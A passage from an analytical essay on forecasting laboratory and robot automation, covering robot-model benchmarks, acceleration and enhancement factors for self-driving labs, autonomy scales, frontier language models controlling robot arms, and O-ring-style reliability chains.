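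When the researchers changed the positions and appearance of objects, the average barely fell, to 70.0%, which they credit to the variety in their simulated data. But π0, which was not trained on that data, also stayed almost level, at 63.2%, so the changes may have been mild. By contrast, the models in RoboDojo lost most of their score when the scene changed.

With a clear bench and objects in familiar positions, LabVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts on a real arm across four tasks, such as pouring liquid or operating a magnetic stirrer. With clutter and unfamiliar positions, its success rate was 74%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which completed 12.8% of RoboDojo's real-world attempts, scored 85% and 71.5% under the same two conditions. Most of the gap between these results and RoboDojo's therefore probably comes from the tasks and the training. In the LabVLA tests, each task had 50 demonstrations,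 and the target object always started within a 5 cm square.

These rates are high for a robot foundation model but low for a laboratory. A protocol of ten such tasks, each succeeding independently 86.5% of the time, would succeed only about 23% of the time (0.865^10). The scripted Liverpool workflow, by contrast, failed about once in 200 samples. Ren and colleagues place their model at the second of four levels of competence, "technician", because it can follow a fixed protocol but can't yet handle precision instruments or change the protocol in response to a measurement.

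Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Pipette*, recorded 30 demonstrations for each of 12 simulated laboratory tasks. To create more training data, they replayed the demonstrations with changes to the lighting, cameras, speed and movements, and kept only the replays that succeeded. The extra data raised the average success rate of the model SmolVLA from 40.4% to 71.8%, and that of another model, π0, from 37.3% to 44.1%.

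A third model, ACT, improved on seven of the 12 tasks, but its average success rate fell from about 60% to 59%. Its success rate fell from 58% to 3% at placing a tube on a balance, and from 67% to 5% at putting a pipette in its rack. Varying the movements seems to have blurred the details that precise placement depends on. With the extra data, no model averaged better than 42% on the placement tasks. Liu, Jin and colleagues have not yet tested any of this on a real robot.

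### Acceleration and enhancement

Researchers usually judge how well a lab chooses experiments by comparing it with a simpler method, the reference strategy. The acceleration factor measures how much sooner the lab reaches a target:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference strategy needs ÷ experiments the lab needs

The enhancement factor measures how much better the lab's best result is after a fixed number of experiments:

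enhancement factor = lab's best result after n experiments ÷ reference strategy's best result after n experiments

The dye samples give a simple example of acceleration. In the physical campaign the researcher asked for every sample, so the agent could not save any work. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues therefore replayed the stored measurements and let the agent choose the order. The agent reached the best of the 28 samples at about its seventh measurement. A random order reaches it at position (28 + 1)/2 = 14.5 on average, so the acceleration factor is 14.5/7, or about 2.1. This factor depends on the reference search. Four of the samples were controls, and a random search that skipped them would take 12.5 measurements on average, which lowers the factor to about 1.8.

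Ada is a self-driving lab that makes thin palladium films and has to balance their conductivity against the temperature needed to process them. Adesiji and colleagues report a simulated campaign, based on Ada's experimental data, that combined the two goals into a single score. After 25 experiments, the score was twice what random selection had achieved, an enhancement factor of 2. After 100 experiments, the campaign had reached a score that random selection needed 10,000 experiments to match, an acceleration factor of 100.

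The same software on the same problem was therefore either twice as good as random selection or a hundred times as fast, depending on the measure. The two figures differ because random selection finds good recipes quickly but excellent ones very slowly. After n random experiments, the best result typically beats a fraction 0.5^(1/n) of all possible recipes. That is 93% after ten experiments and 99.3% after a hundred, which often leaves little room for a better result. But finding the very best recipes at random can take thousands more experiments.

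The problem itself also limits the enhancement factor. If a typical recipe scores 50 and the best possible one scores 100, no lab can have a factor above 2, however good its software. The factor also depends on the scale used for scoring. Scores of 20 and 10 give a factor of 2, but adding 100 points to every score lowers the factor to 120/110, or 1.09, with no change in the search.

Acceleration depends on the target, though it doesn't depend on the scale in this way. Random selection needs about 69 experiments for an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%, and about 693 for the top 0.1%. If a lab reaches those targets in 15 and 30 experiments, its acceleration factor is 4.6 for the top 1% and 23 for the top 0.1%, and a developer could honestly report either.

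### What the published factors show

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving labs in a literature search, of which about 40% made a direct effort to benchmark performance. The 33 acceleration factors they list range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The factors tended to be higher for problems with more settings to adjust, presumably because random selection wastes more experiments when there are more combinations.

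Their conclusion describes this median as the advantage over random sampling, but only some of the 33 comparisons used random sampling as the reference. Sorting the listed values by reference strategy gives a more varied picture:

| Reference strategy | Number of values | Median factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Evenly spread experiments (a grid or similar) | 6 | About 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
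| Another search algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | Both 1.3 |

The rows cover different problems, so the reference strategy doesn't explain all of the variation. Several teams have studied one problem, making a barrel-like structure as tough as possible, which allows a closer comparison. For this problem, the factor is 1.42 against standard Bayesian optimisation, between 2 and 8 against random selection, and 18 or 56 against a grid of 600 designs. The last two values come from the same study, which used the grid's best result as the target for 18 and the Bayesian search's best result for 56.

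Speedup factors measured against different references can, in principle, be multiplied. If an improved algorithm is 1.42 times as fast as standard Bayesian optimisation, and the standard version is 4 times as fast as random selection, the improved one should be about 5.7 times as fast as random selection. This works only if both comparisons used the same target on the same problem, which is rare in published studies.

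The comparison with people is the most relevant to forecasting how much faster science will go, but it has the least data. One of the two values comes from a problem with a single setting, a synthesis temperature, where people needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. The other compares people with random selection. A larger study, which the list of factors leaves out, had 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser look for the best conditions for the same reaction. After five experiments the chemists' yields were 15% higher, but by the 15th the optimiser had passed their average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This suggests that prior knowledge gives people an early lead, which software may not overcome in a short campaign.

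Enhancement factors also vary because researchers use the name for two different quantities. The values mostly lie between 1 and 2 when researchers compare the best results, as in the definition above, but go as high as 23 when they count how many excellent recipes each strategy has found. Both quantities tend to peak after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting and then decline, because random selection gradually catches up. A lab with four settings would gain most from its software in the first 40 to 80 experiments.

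Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors come from physical experiments. Nineteen come from replaying stored data and seven from computer models of the material. A replay has no handling errors or instrument drift, so the factor measures only how well the software searches and can double without any improvement in laboratory robots. Even the physical comparisons often leave out the experiments a team ran beforehand to set up the lab and choose the range of recipes.

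An acceleration factor is also based on the number of experiments rather than days. A lab that needs a sixth as many experiments and runs ten times as many per day would reach its target 60 times faster, but its acceleration factor would be only 6.

### Seven metrics and six levels

Volk and Abolhasani proposed a fuller description in 2024, with seven metrics: degree of autonomy, operational lifetime, throughput, experimental precision, material usage, accessible parameter space (the range of recipes that the equipment can make) and optimisation efficiency. Acceleration and enhancement fall under optimisation efficiency. The Liverpool robot had an operational lifetime of at least eight days with human help, a throughput of four experiments per working hour, and a parameter space of more than 98 million possible experiments.

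A profile like this is useful because a lab can do very well on one metric and poorly on another. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, or about 13,000 an hour. In each experiment, a microscope photographs a tiny well of cells, which is much simpler than preparing and testing a catalyst. Throughput figures are therefore only comparable between labs that do similar work.

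Other researchers classify labs by how many decisions people have handed over. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, proposes the BASE scale, which has six levels:

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Nothing without a person |
| 1 | Scripted | Follows a fixed list, even if the sample has broken |
| 2 | Reflexive | Adjusts itself using a simple signal, as in autofocus |
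| 3 | Heuristic | Interprets data during the experiment and looks for features of interest |
| 4 | Supervisory | Plans a campaign over many samples, with a person able to veto |
| 5 | Autonomous | Forms hypotheses and revises its models without human intervention |

Le Houx designed the scale for large shared facilities, such as X-ray and neutron sources, where visiting researchers get only 48 to 96 hours and can't use that time to train software. This is why he emphasises Level 3. Raw X-ray data often need heavy computation before they show anything recognisable, and the system has to finish it while there is still time to react. He suggests that the whole loop, from measurement to response, should take at most a tenth of the time in which the sample changes noticeably. If a crack grows by 1 micrometre per second and the researcher wants to follow it in steps of 0.1 micrometres, the sample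 changes every 100 milliseconds, so the loop must finish within 10 milliseconds. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard fast network takes about 80 milliseconds.

The scale fits ordinary self-driving labs less well. A lab that uses Bayesian optimisation plans a campaign over many samples, as at Level 4, but it may base its decisions on a single number, as at Level 2. The levels also leave out reliability. Le Houx deliberately measures who makes the decisions and ignores mechanical sophistication, so a lab that often breaks down could still rank near the top. Forecasters using the scale would also need a figure for how long a lab runs unassisted.

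### Two prominent campaigns

In 2026, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to work on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of producing proteins without growing living cells. According to Scientific American, the companies reported in a preprint that the system ran more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds of experiments and cut the cost of producing protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

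A 40% lower cost means about 1.67 times as much protein per dollar. This ratio is not an enhancement factor, because it compares the result with an earlier published one rather than with a second strategy given the same 36,000 reactions. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from the model's choices and how much from the large number of reactions that Ginkgo's equipment could run. The share of the work done by humans would also matter for judging autonomy, but Scientific American gives no figure for it.

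Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, thinks the model proved to be a competent experimentalist. He compares his company's automation to Waymo's driverless cars of five years ago. Andrew Beam, of the start-up Lila Sciences, argues that large numbers of experiments will produce slightly better drugs but no breakthroughs, because great discoveries have mostly been limited by ideas. Both have a commercial interest, since Ginkgo sells the equipment and Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning. The Ginkgo result fits either view, because both would expect improvements like cheaper protein.

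The A-Lab at Berkeley makes new inorganic materials from powders. Robots mix and heat the ingredients and examine the product with X-rays, and an AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next round. The lab reportedly works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that figure has no stated reference strategy, so it can't be compared with the acceleration factors above.

Le Houx gives the A-Lab as his example of Level 5 and describes its loop as entirely independent of human supervision. Scientific American's account seems inconsistent with this. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots can't always recover, so a graduate student gets an alert at night and tries to fix the problem remotely. People also set the direction of the research and decide what to test next. The A-Lab sounds closer to Level 4 by Le Houx's own definition.

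The A-Lab's best-known claim, which its developers published in *Nature* in 2023, was that the lab had made dozens of new materials on its own within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. An acceleration factor would not have revealed the problem, because it is calculated by counting the experiments needed to reach a target and assuming that the lab can tell when it has reached it. If the software mistakes a known compound for a new one, the lab appears to be faster.

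## Do these capabilities advance together?

The venture capital firm a16z describes the technical building blocks for bringing frontier AI into the physical world as "maturing concurrently", and counts robot models and AI scientists among the fields involved. These fields probably are advancing together, but that doesn't show whether they share a cause, or therefore how much news about robot arms should change a forecast for automated laboratories.

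### The case for a common cause

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are the obvious candidate for a shared source of progress. They now do three jobs that used to need separate software. They plan experiments, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo. They write code for laboratory robots, as in ABC-Bench. And in 2026 researchers began using them to steer robot arms. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists five technical reports on steering robot arms with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September. An improvement in judging distances from a picture, or in noticing that a step has failed, could help with all three jobs.

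According to Epoch AI, the robot foundation models of Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind also build on pretrained vision-language models, which take in images and text.

Still, one model can be excellent at one of these jobs and very poor at another. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got a perfect score for its laboratory code in ABC-Bench. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the same model controlled a simulated arm in kitchen tasks and completed fewer than 5.5% of them. A common cause can therefore produce two capabilities years apart if one job demands much more of the model than the other.

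### The case against

Robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes robotics as only weakly coupled to frontier models. The full essay, in the newsletter ameliakmichael, notes that Physical Intelligence's π0 uses an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion, both far from the frontier. It explains that once such a model can recognise a cup and understand an instruction to pick it up, a more capable one adds little, because a different part of the system works out the movement.

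That other part needs data on movement, and no existing source supplies it the way the internet supplies text. Companies pay people to steer robots by hand and record the results. Videos of people doing chores are plentiful, but they don't contain the commands a robot would need to do the same chores. Companies also train robots in simulation, but they usually add real-world data for tasks with delicate contact.

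Using data through mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates that the largest manipulation models typically use about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in other domains. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took about 6 × 10^22 operations to train, while xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or roughly 8,000 times as many. Epoch concludes that compute doesn't seem to be the bottleneck for manipulation. Developers would presumably buy more compute if they had enough data to use it on.

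The 1% figure depends on what counts as a manipulation model, though. Epoch's list includes PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 system in which a large language model chose among a robot's learned skills. It lists the system at 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, the same as the language model and more than any 2025 robot model on the list. By the same rule, a robot arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra would count as using 100% of frontier compute. The 1% figure fairly describes how much compute developers use for robot-specific training, but it doesn't limit what a robot can do when controlled by a model built for other purposes.

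Training compute has also grown at similar rates for robotic manipulation models and frontier AI models. Epoch's trend line for manipulation models rises about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025, while compute for frontier training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025. The gap between the two has therefore hardly closed.

### Language models at the controls

If frontier models drive progress in robotics, better ones should control robots better. Several groups tested this in 2026, with very different results.

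Berman and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave twelve language models control of simulated and real robots in several ways. In their test of direct control of an arm, the model specified one small gripper movement at a time and received camera images and force readings after each one. Each model tried each of 40 kitchen tasks five times. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and several models completed none. But newer models reached, touched and grasped objects more often than older ones before failing.

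In the indirect version, a robot foundation model called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. Every language model did much better this way, but still worse than MolmoAct on its own. Mythos Preview in particular overrode good suggestions too often. However, on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, pairing it with the strongest language models produced some successes. The size of that benefit is uncertain because each model had only 36 trials.

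Berman and colleagues added a cursor that the model could place on the image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Scores for direct control therefore depend partly on the tools that researchers supply.

Two months later, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on the 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of both arms, and replied with a target for one or both grippers. Ordinary software calculated the joint angles. The model had no depth measurements and no ready-made "pick" or "place" commands.

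GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of its 2,100 attempts and outperformed all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same interface. The table compares their success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the 40.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
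| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Open instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

Astra leads because it is far better at following unfamiliar instructions and coping with changed scenes. It does worse than the robot models wherever the movement itself is hard. In one game, the robot has to pick the tile that matches its opponent's play. Astra could identify the right tile but never completed the task, while the best robot model succeeded 90% of the time. But Astra arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40% of attempts, while no robot model succeeded at all. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages and the robot models did not.

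The robot models had improved quickly too. The best score on this leaderboard was 8.8% on 3 July, and DM0.5 had reached 19.3% by 10 September. That is a doubling time of about 61 days, with no general-purpose language model controlling the arms. The estimate is rough because it rests on two snapshots and developers may have submitted models they had finished earlier. But it means that a fast rise in language models' scores doesn't by itself show that language models are driving the field's progress.

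Zhang and colleagues also tested Astra on real robot arms but stopped early. Astra repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They kept 33 trials across 12 tasks, and one trial, which involved stacking bowls, fully succeeded. These trials are a selected subset of an unfinished test, so the 3% success rate isn't a fair estimate of what Astra can do.

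Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, got much better results from the same model on real robot arms. They let Astra write and run its own programs during the task, gave it a depth camera on the wrist, and allowed up to two hours per attempt. They also built a faster version that groups routine movements so that Astra doesn't have to pause for reasoning after each one. Times and costs in the table are averages over successful attempts.

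| Task | Successes | Time and cost | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37 min, $16.62 | 5 of 5; 8 min, $3.82 |
| Build a block pyramid | 10 of 10 | 22 min, $11.69 | 5 of 5; 10 min, $4.19 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 21 min, $9.92 | 5 of 5; 7 min, $2.82 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28 min, $14.93 | Not tested |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 min, $21.07 | 5 of 5; 17 min, $7.52 |
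| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min, $8.24 | 4 of 5; 4 min, $1.69 |
| Fold a towel in sequence | 5 of 5 | 51 min, $24.14 | Not tested |
| Fold both ends at once | 3 of 5 | 21 min, $7.46 | Not tested |

Much of Astra's success came from watching the results of its actions and adjusting. When a tube fell over on release, Astra tilted its next grasp by 15 degrees, set the tube down upright and pulled back to check that it stayed upright. Jia and colleagues compared this with ASPIRE, a method in which Astra writes a program, refines it in simulation and on the robot, and then runs it unchanged. ASPIRE's pyramid program worked in all 25 simulated trials but in one of ten real ones, while Astra succeeded in ten out of ten when controlling the robot live.

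The same model nearly always failed on one group's hardware and nearly always succeeded on another's. The tasks, robots and time limits all differed, so it is impossible to say how much each one mattered. Berman and colleagues' cursor result suggests to me that depth information mattered a lot, but nobody has tested this by repeating Zhang and colleagues' hardware trials with a depth camera.

Simulated results also vary with the benchmark. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra completed 92.1% of 800 attempts at tasks that require the robot to remember something, such as how many times it has done an action. The best entry on that benchmark's leaderboard scored 60.8%, though another system reached 79.1% with Astra as its planner. But on RoboDojo's memory tasks, Astra came behind DM0.5. A forecaster who saw only one of these benchmarks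 would misjudge which system is ahead.

### Robocurve's doubling time

Most of these studies focus on one model, so they are poor evidence about trends. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) instead tested nine frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same pair of real robot arms in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. Most of the team work at Robocurve, which evaluates AI models on robots.

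The test used six RoboDojo tasks: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Some models ran at several settings, such as more reasoning or faster service, giving 15 configurations. Each made 20 attempts at every task, for 1,800 attempts in all. A model could make at most 40 moves per attempt, and software capped how far an arm could travel in one move. Scores give partial credit. Putting one of three objects in the safe earns 25%, for example, and a full score requires all three inside and the lid closed.

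Gemini 4 Argon had the best average, 48.4%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. These scores mostly reflect steady partial progress, because the models rarely finished a task. They seldom got stuck, and usually ran out of moves or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

Strong models differed from weak ones largely in how many moves they wasted. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the bowl-stacking task, the bowls' walls are so thin that the gripper gives the same reading whether or not it is holding one. Stronger models learned to lift the bowl and look, while weaker ones often let go of a bowl they had already grasped and tried again. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts and the four weaker ones in at most 25%.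 Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in six out of ten attempts on RoboDojo's own version of the task, so the best language models may already match a good robot model on it.

Leet and colleagues estimated the speed of progress by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of scores over time, using only configurations that set a new record when their model came out. The fitted scores double every 53.9 days. They resampled their trials 20,000 times and refitted the line, which gave a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days for the doubling time.

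I would not put much weight on this number, for several reasons.

The data cover about two doublings at most, because the earliest model came out on 9 July and the latest in the autumn. The trend line uses only record-setting models, and dropping any one of them moves the estimated doubling time to between 44.3 and 61.1 days.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on one near-tie. Gemini 4 Argon beat Opus 5.5 by 0.13 percentage points, and in 55% of the resamples it didn't set a record. The doubling time is around 53 days in the resamples where it does and around 42 days in the rest, where the last record dates from September. A lead of 0.13 points averaged over 120 attempts comes to about 16 points in total, which is less than the credit for putting a single object in the safe. If the grader had misjudged one object in one attempt, the headline doubling time could have been about 12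 days shorter.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test, also graded how far each attempt had got, using footage from three cameras. This could distort the doubling time if its grading errors grow with the skill of the model being graded. For example, if Astra tends to accept near misses as successes, scores would rise too fast as models improve, because better models produce more near misses. Having people mark a sample of the videos would settle this. An error that affected all models in the same proportion wouldn't change the doubling time, and a bias towards itself can't explain the top two places, which went to models from Google and Anthropic.

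The trend is also limited because scores cannot exceed 100%. Leet and colleagues borrowed their method from METR, which tracks the time horizons of AI models on software tasks, and those can double indefinitely. From 48.4%, this trend would reach 100% in about eight weeks. It would break down sooner if the bottle task remains as hard as it was. Across the best configuration of each model, only six of 180 attempts stood at least one bottle upright, partly because the bottles were at the edge of the arms' reach. Without any points for bottles, full marks on the other five tasks would give an average of 83%.

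Odds are a better way to extrapolate a score that has a ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that the best score rose from 16% to 48% in three months. The percentage tripled, and extrapolating that growth for another three months gives an impossible 144%. The odds rose 4.8-fold, from 16:84 to 48:52, and extrapolating that growth gives about 82%. The forecasts differ this much even though both methods fit the past scores equally well.

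The interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days accounts only for chance in individual attempts, not for the choice of six tasks, the limit of 40 moves or the single type of robot. Leet and colleagues expect that more moves would raise every model's completion rate, so a different limit could well have produced a different trend. The study does establish that the newest models control these arms much better than models from July do, which is impressive even if the rate of improvement is uncertain.

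### Could frontier models overtake robotics?

ameliakmichael argues that robotics might advance suddenly, even if it is only weakly coupled to frontier models today. Above some threshold, a frontier model could control robots itself or direct a robot foundation model that handles the fast movements. It could also help researchers train better robot models by building more realistic simulators, extracting movements from ordinary video, or inventing new training methods. None of these routes requires robotics companies to finish collecting their data. If robotics advanced this way, a forecast extrapolated from the amount of robot data would be too late.

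The Foundation for American Innovation published the essay on 17 August 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI released Astra. The essay observed that new frontier models don't usually lead to better robot models. That may still be true of robot models, but it stopped being true of direct control almost immediately.

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes how an advance in language models could spread quickly to many kinds of robot. Engineers currently fit each type of robot with its own model, which takes a lot of work. A language model runs in the cloud and can in principle operate any robot with an internet connection, with no new sensors or processors on board. If that became normal, one update could improve robot arms, vehicles and laboratory equipment on the same day. Progress in these areas would then be much more closely linked than it is now, so forecasters shouldn't treat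 the dependence between them as fixed.

The usual reply is that language models are too slow. Berman and colleagues calculate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, whereas language models were producing one every two and a half to five seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A fixed arm can wait between commands, but Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning took so long that some arms overheated while holding awkward positions. Delay is also a problem when objects are moving, and Astra missed items on a conveyor belt in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

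Faster models would help only up to a point. In one 48.6-minute assembly run reported by Jia and colleagues, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and arm movement took 23.5%. Even if the model had planned and reasoned instantly, the arm would still have moved for more than 11 minutes, because the model had chosen a slow way to do the job.

The objection about cost has weakened fastest. Leet and colleagues found that the lowest price per completed subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheapest model, cost $0.38 and took about four minutes per subtask, whereas the fastest setting of Astra cost $4.51 and took 1.1 minutes. Neither would suit a laundry, where the 51 minutes and $24 per towel that Jia and colleagues reported would be far too slow and expensive. They might suit a weekly job that nobody would pay an engineer to automate.

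Precision is harder to assess because Astra's results vary widely by task. It scored 4% on RoboDojo's precision tasks, but it inserted a peg in 92% of attempts on the memory benchmark and assembled close-fitting parts in tests by Jia and colleagues. Demonstrations lowered its overall success rate on RoboDojo. In a matched set of attempts, the rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with one example in images and positions, and to 12.9% with one in words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may already interpret the tasks correctly but fail to carry them out, so an example adds little. It may also copy positions from the example that don't fit the new scene. The weakness seems to depend on the task and on the visual information the model receives, which suggests that better interfaces will remove some of it.

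Controlling contact forces may be harder to improve. A person who feels a pen lid start to slip adjusts within a fraction of a second, but a language model that receives new images only after a movement ends can't correct the slip in time. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra did well at navigation and many handling tasks but was unreliable when it had to control an object within a robot's hand, which fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues caution that the failures in their own tests could come from poor physical understanding, poor perception or a crude interface, and that the tests can't distinguish between these causes.

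One way to avoid the large model's slowness and cost is to use it to train a smaller one. Jia and colleagues collected 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra and trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3.6, on them. On one benchmark, whose tasks were absent from the training data, the smaller model's success rate rose from 0.8% to 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra. If this carries over to real robots, frontier models would relieve the shortage of robot data by generating it. Progress in robotics would then follow progress in frontier models after a delay, while the robots themselves ran cheaply on small models.

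These capabilities could also advance separately. The essay acknowledges that robots may need data collected by hand, and that coding agents, though useful, had not yet dramatically sped up robotics. It also says that ordinary robot models may become very good first, which would make the question irrelevant. Scores on the RoboDojo leaderboard rose over the summer, which is some evidence that this could happen.

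### Telling a shared cause from co-movement

Any two rising trends will be correlated, whatever the cause, so comparing trend lines is nearly useless here. The language models in Leet and colleagues' study and the robot models on the RoboDojo leaderboard both doubled their scores in roughly two months. That could reflect a shared technical advance, a rush of money and talent into robotics, or developers learning how to score well on a new benchmark.

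Individual releases are more informative. If general ability makes these capabilities advance together, a model that is unusually good for its date at planning experiments should also be unusually good for its date at controlling an arm. The limited evidence looks mixed. GPT-6 Sol missed 59% of its grasps, hardly better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed 64%. Berman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor by 24 points at correcting a robot's turns, but fell from 15% to 3% at getting around invisible walls. If a release can improve one navigation skill while worsening another, it won't necessarily improve navigation, handling and laboratory work together.

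The cleanest test is to change only the model and keep the robots, instructions, tools and time limits fixed. A tester would run each new release on an arm, a navigation course and a laboratory campaign. If releases repeatedly raised all three scores at once, a shared cause would be the natural explanation. The tester would also need a comparison group of robots that don't use the new model. If their scores rose just as much over the same weeks, the release was probably not responsible.

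Astra's release comes closest so far to showing that these capabilities advance together. Astra scored about 25 times as high as GPT-5.5 on the same simulated handling tasks, and it also did well at navigation. But these results come from separate studies with different interfaces, and none included a laboratory campaign. A laboratory like Ginkgo's could run one by giving the old and new models the same number of reactions and comparing what each found.

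## When does combined capability matter more than separate benchmark results?

A language model that is better at planning experiments helps a laboratory only if the laboratory can carry out its plans. Separate tests of planning, handling and measurement don't show how often all three steps will succeed in the same run, and that rate can be far lower than any of the individual scores.

### A task with twelve steps

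Suppose a robot has to plan an experiment, carry out ten handling steps and measure the result. Planning succeeds 95% of the time, each handling step 95% and measurement 98%. (These numbers are illustrative.) The run is worthless if any step fails, and a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. The whole task then succeeds about 56% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95^10 × 0.98 ≈ 0.56

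| Change | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Perfect measurement | 57% |
| Perfect planning | 59% |
| Handling steps at 99% | 84% |
| One retry for each handling step | 91% |
| One retry for each handling step, and perfect planning | 96% |

Perfect planning would raise the share of experiments finished by only three percentage points, because the robot plans once per run. Raising the handling score from 95% to 99% would add 28 points, because each run has ten handling steps. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that planning was solved when the number of finished experiments had hardly changed.

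Retries help even more. If the robot can retry each failed handling step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05²). All ten steps then succeed in about 97.5% of runs, and the whole task succeeds in 91%. Planning is now the weakest part. Perfecting it would raise the whole task's success rate by nearly five percentage points, while perfecting the handling would raise it by about two.

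This result assumes that the robot detects every failure, can undo it, and is as likely to succeed on the second attempt as on the first. Real robots often fall short on all three. In RoboDojo, many models tried to insert a key they had failed to line up, and in Robocurve's trials, robots made some mistakes they could not undo, such as shooting a pen lid out of reach. If the robot could detect and undo only half of its failures, it would complete the whole task 71% of the time instead of 91%. If it detected and undid them all but the second attempt worked only half the time, because whatever caused the first failure was still there, it would complete the task 72% of the time.

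Failures that share a cause also change the starting figure of 56%. A badly calibrated camera might spoil several steps in the same run and leave other runs unaffected. More runs would then succeed from start to finish with the same component scores, though retries would help less. Forecasters face the same problem when they combine the chances of several milestones.

### The O-ring model

Economists have studied chains like this for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In his model, a worker's skill at a task, q, is the average share of the product's full value that survives when that worker does the task. Expected output is

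E(y) = k^a × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of capital, a is how strongly output responds to it, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone works perfectly. The part in brackets is the same multiplication as in the twelve-step task.

Two workers can both score 0.95 on a task but fail in different ways. One does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, while the other always loses 5% of the product's value. After ten steps, the first delivers a perfect product in 60% of runs and the second delivers 60% of the value in every run. An average score doesn't distinguish between them, which might not matter to a factory making a bulk chemical but would certainly matter to a researcher with one irreplaceable sample.

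Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of a good one. This assumption is less safe for robots. If an experiment has a 56% chance of success, a laboratory with plenty of material can run it twice and have an 80% chance that at least one run succeeds. But someone or something has to be able to tell which run worked.

Because the qualities multiply, an improvement in one task is worth more when the others are good. Perfect planning adds 2.9 points when each handling step succeeds 95% of the time and 4.4 points when each succeeds 99% of the time. In Kremer's model, firms therefore group workers of similar skill, and more skilled workers make products that require more tasks. By analogy, the best planning software would be worth most in the laboratories with the best robots, so convergence might appear in a few well-equipped laboratories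 long before it spread. Long procedures would also become practical quite suddenly, because a robot with a 95% success rate per step has a better than even chance of completing 13 steps in a row, and raising that rate to 99% extends this to 68 steps.

In another version of the model, workers do the tasks in sequence and throw away defective products along the way. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt did the face and hands. The most skilled worker comes last because a late mistake wastes everyone's earlier work. The same applies to a robot that has to start over after a failure. If a job has ten one-hour steps, each with a 5% chance of failure, failures at the last step waste about six times as many hours per run as failures at the first, even though fewer runs reach it. An average success rate per step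 doesn't show this difference.

### Weak links

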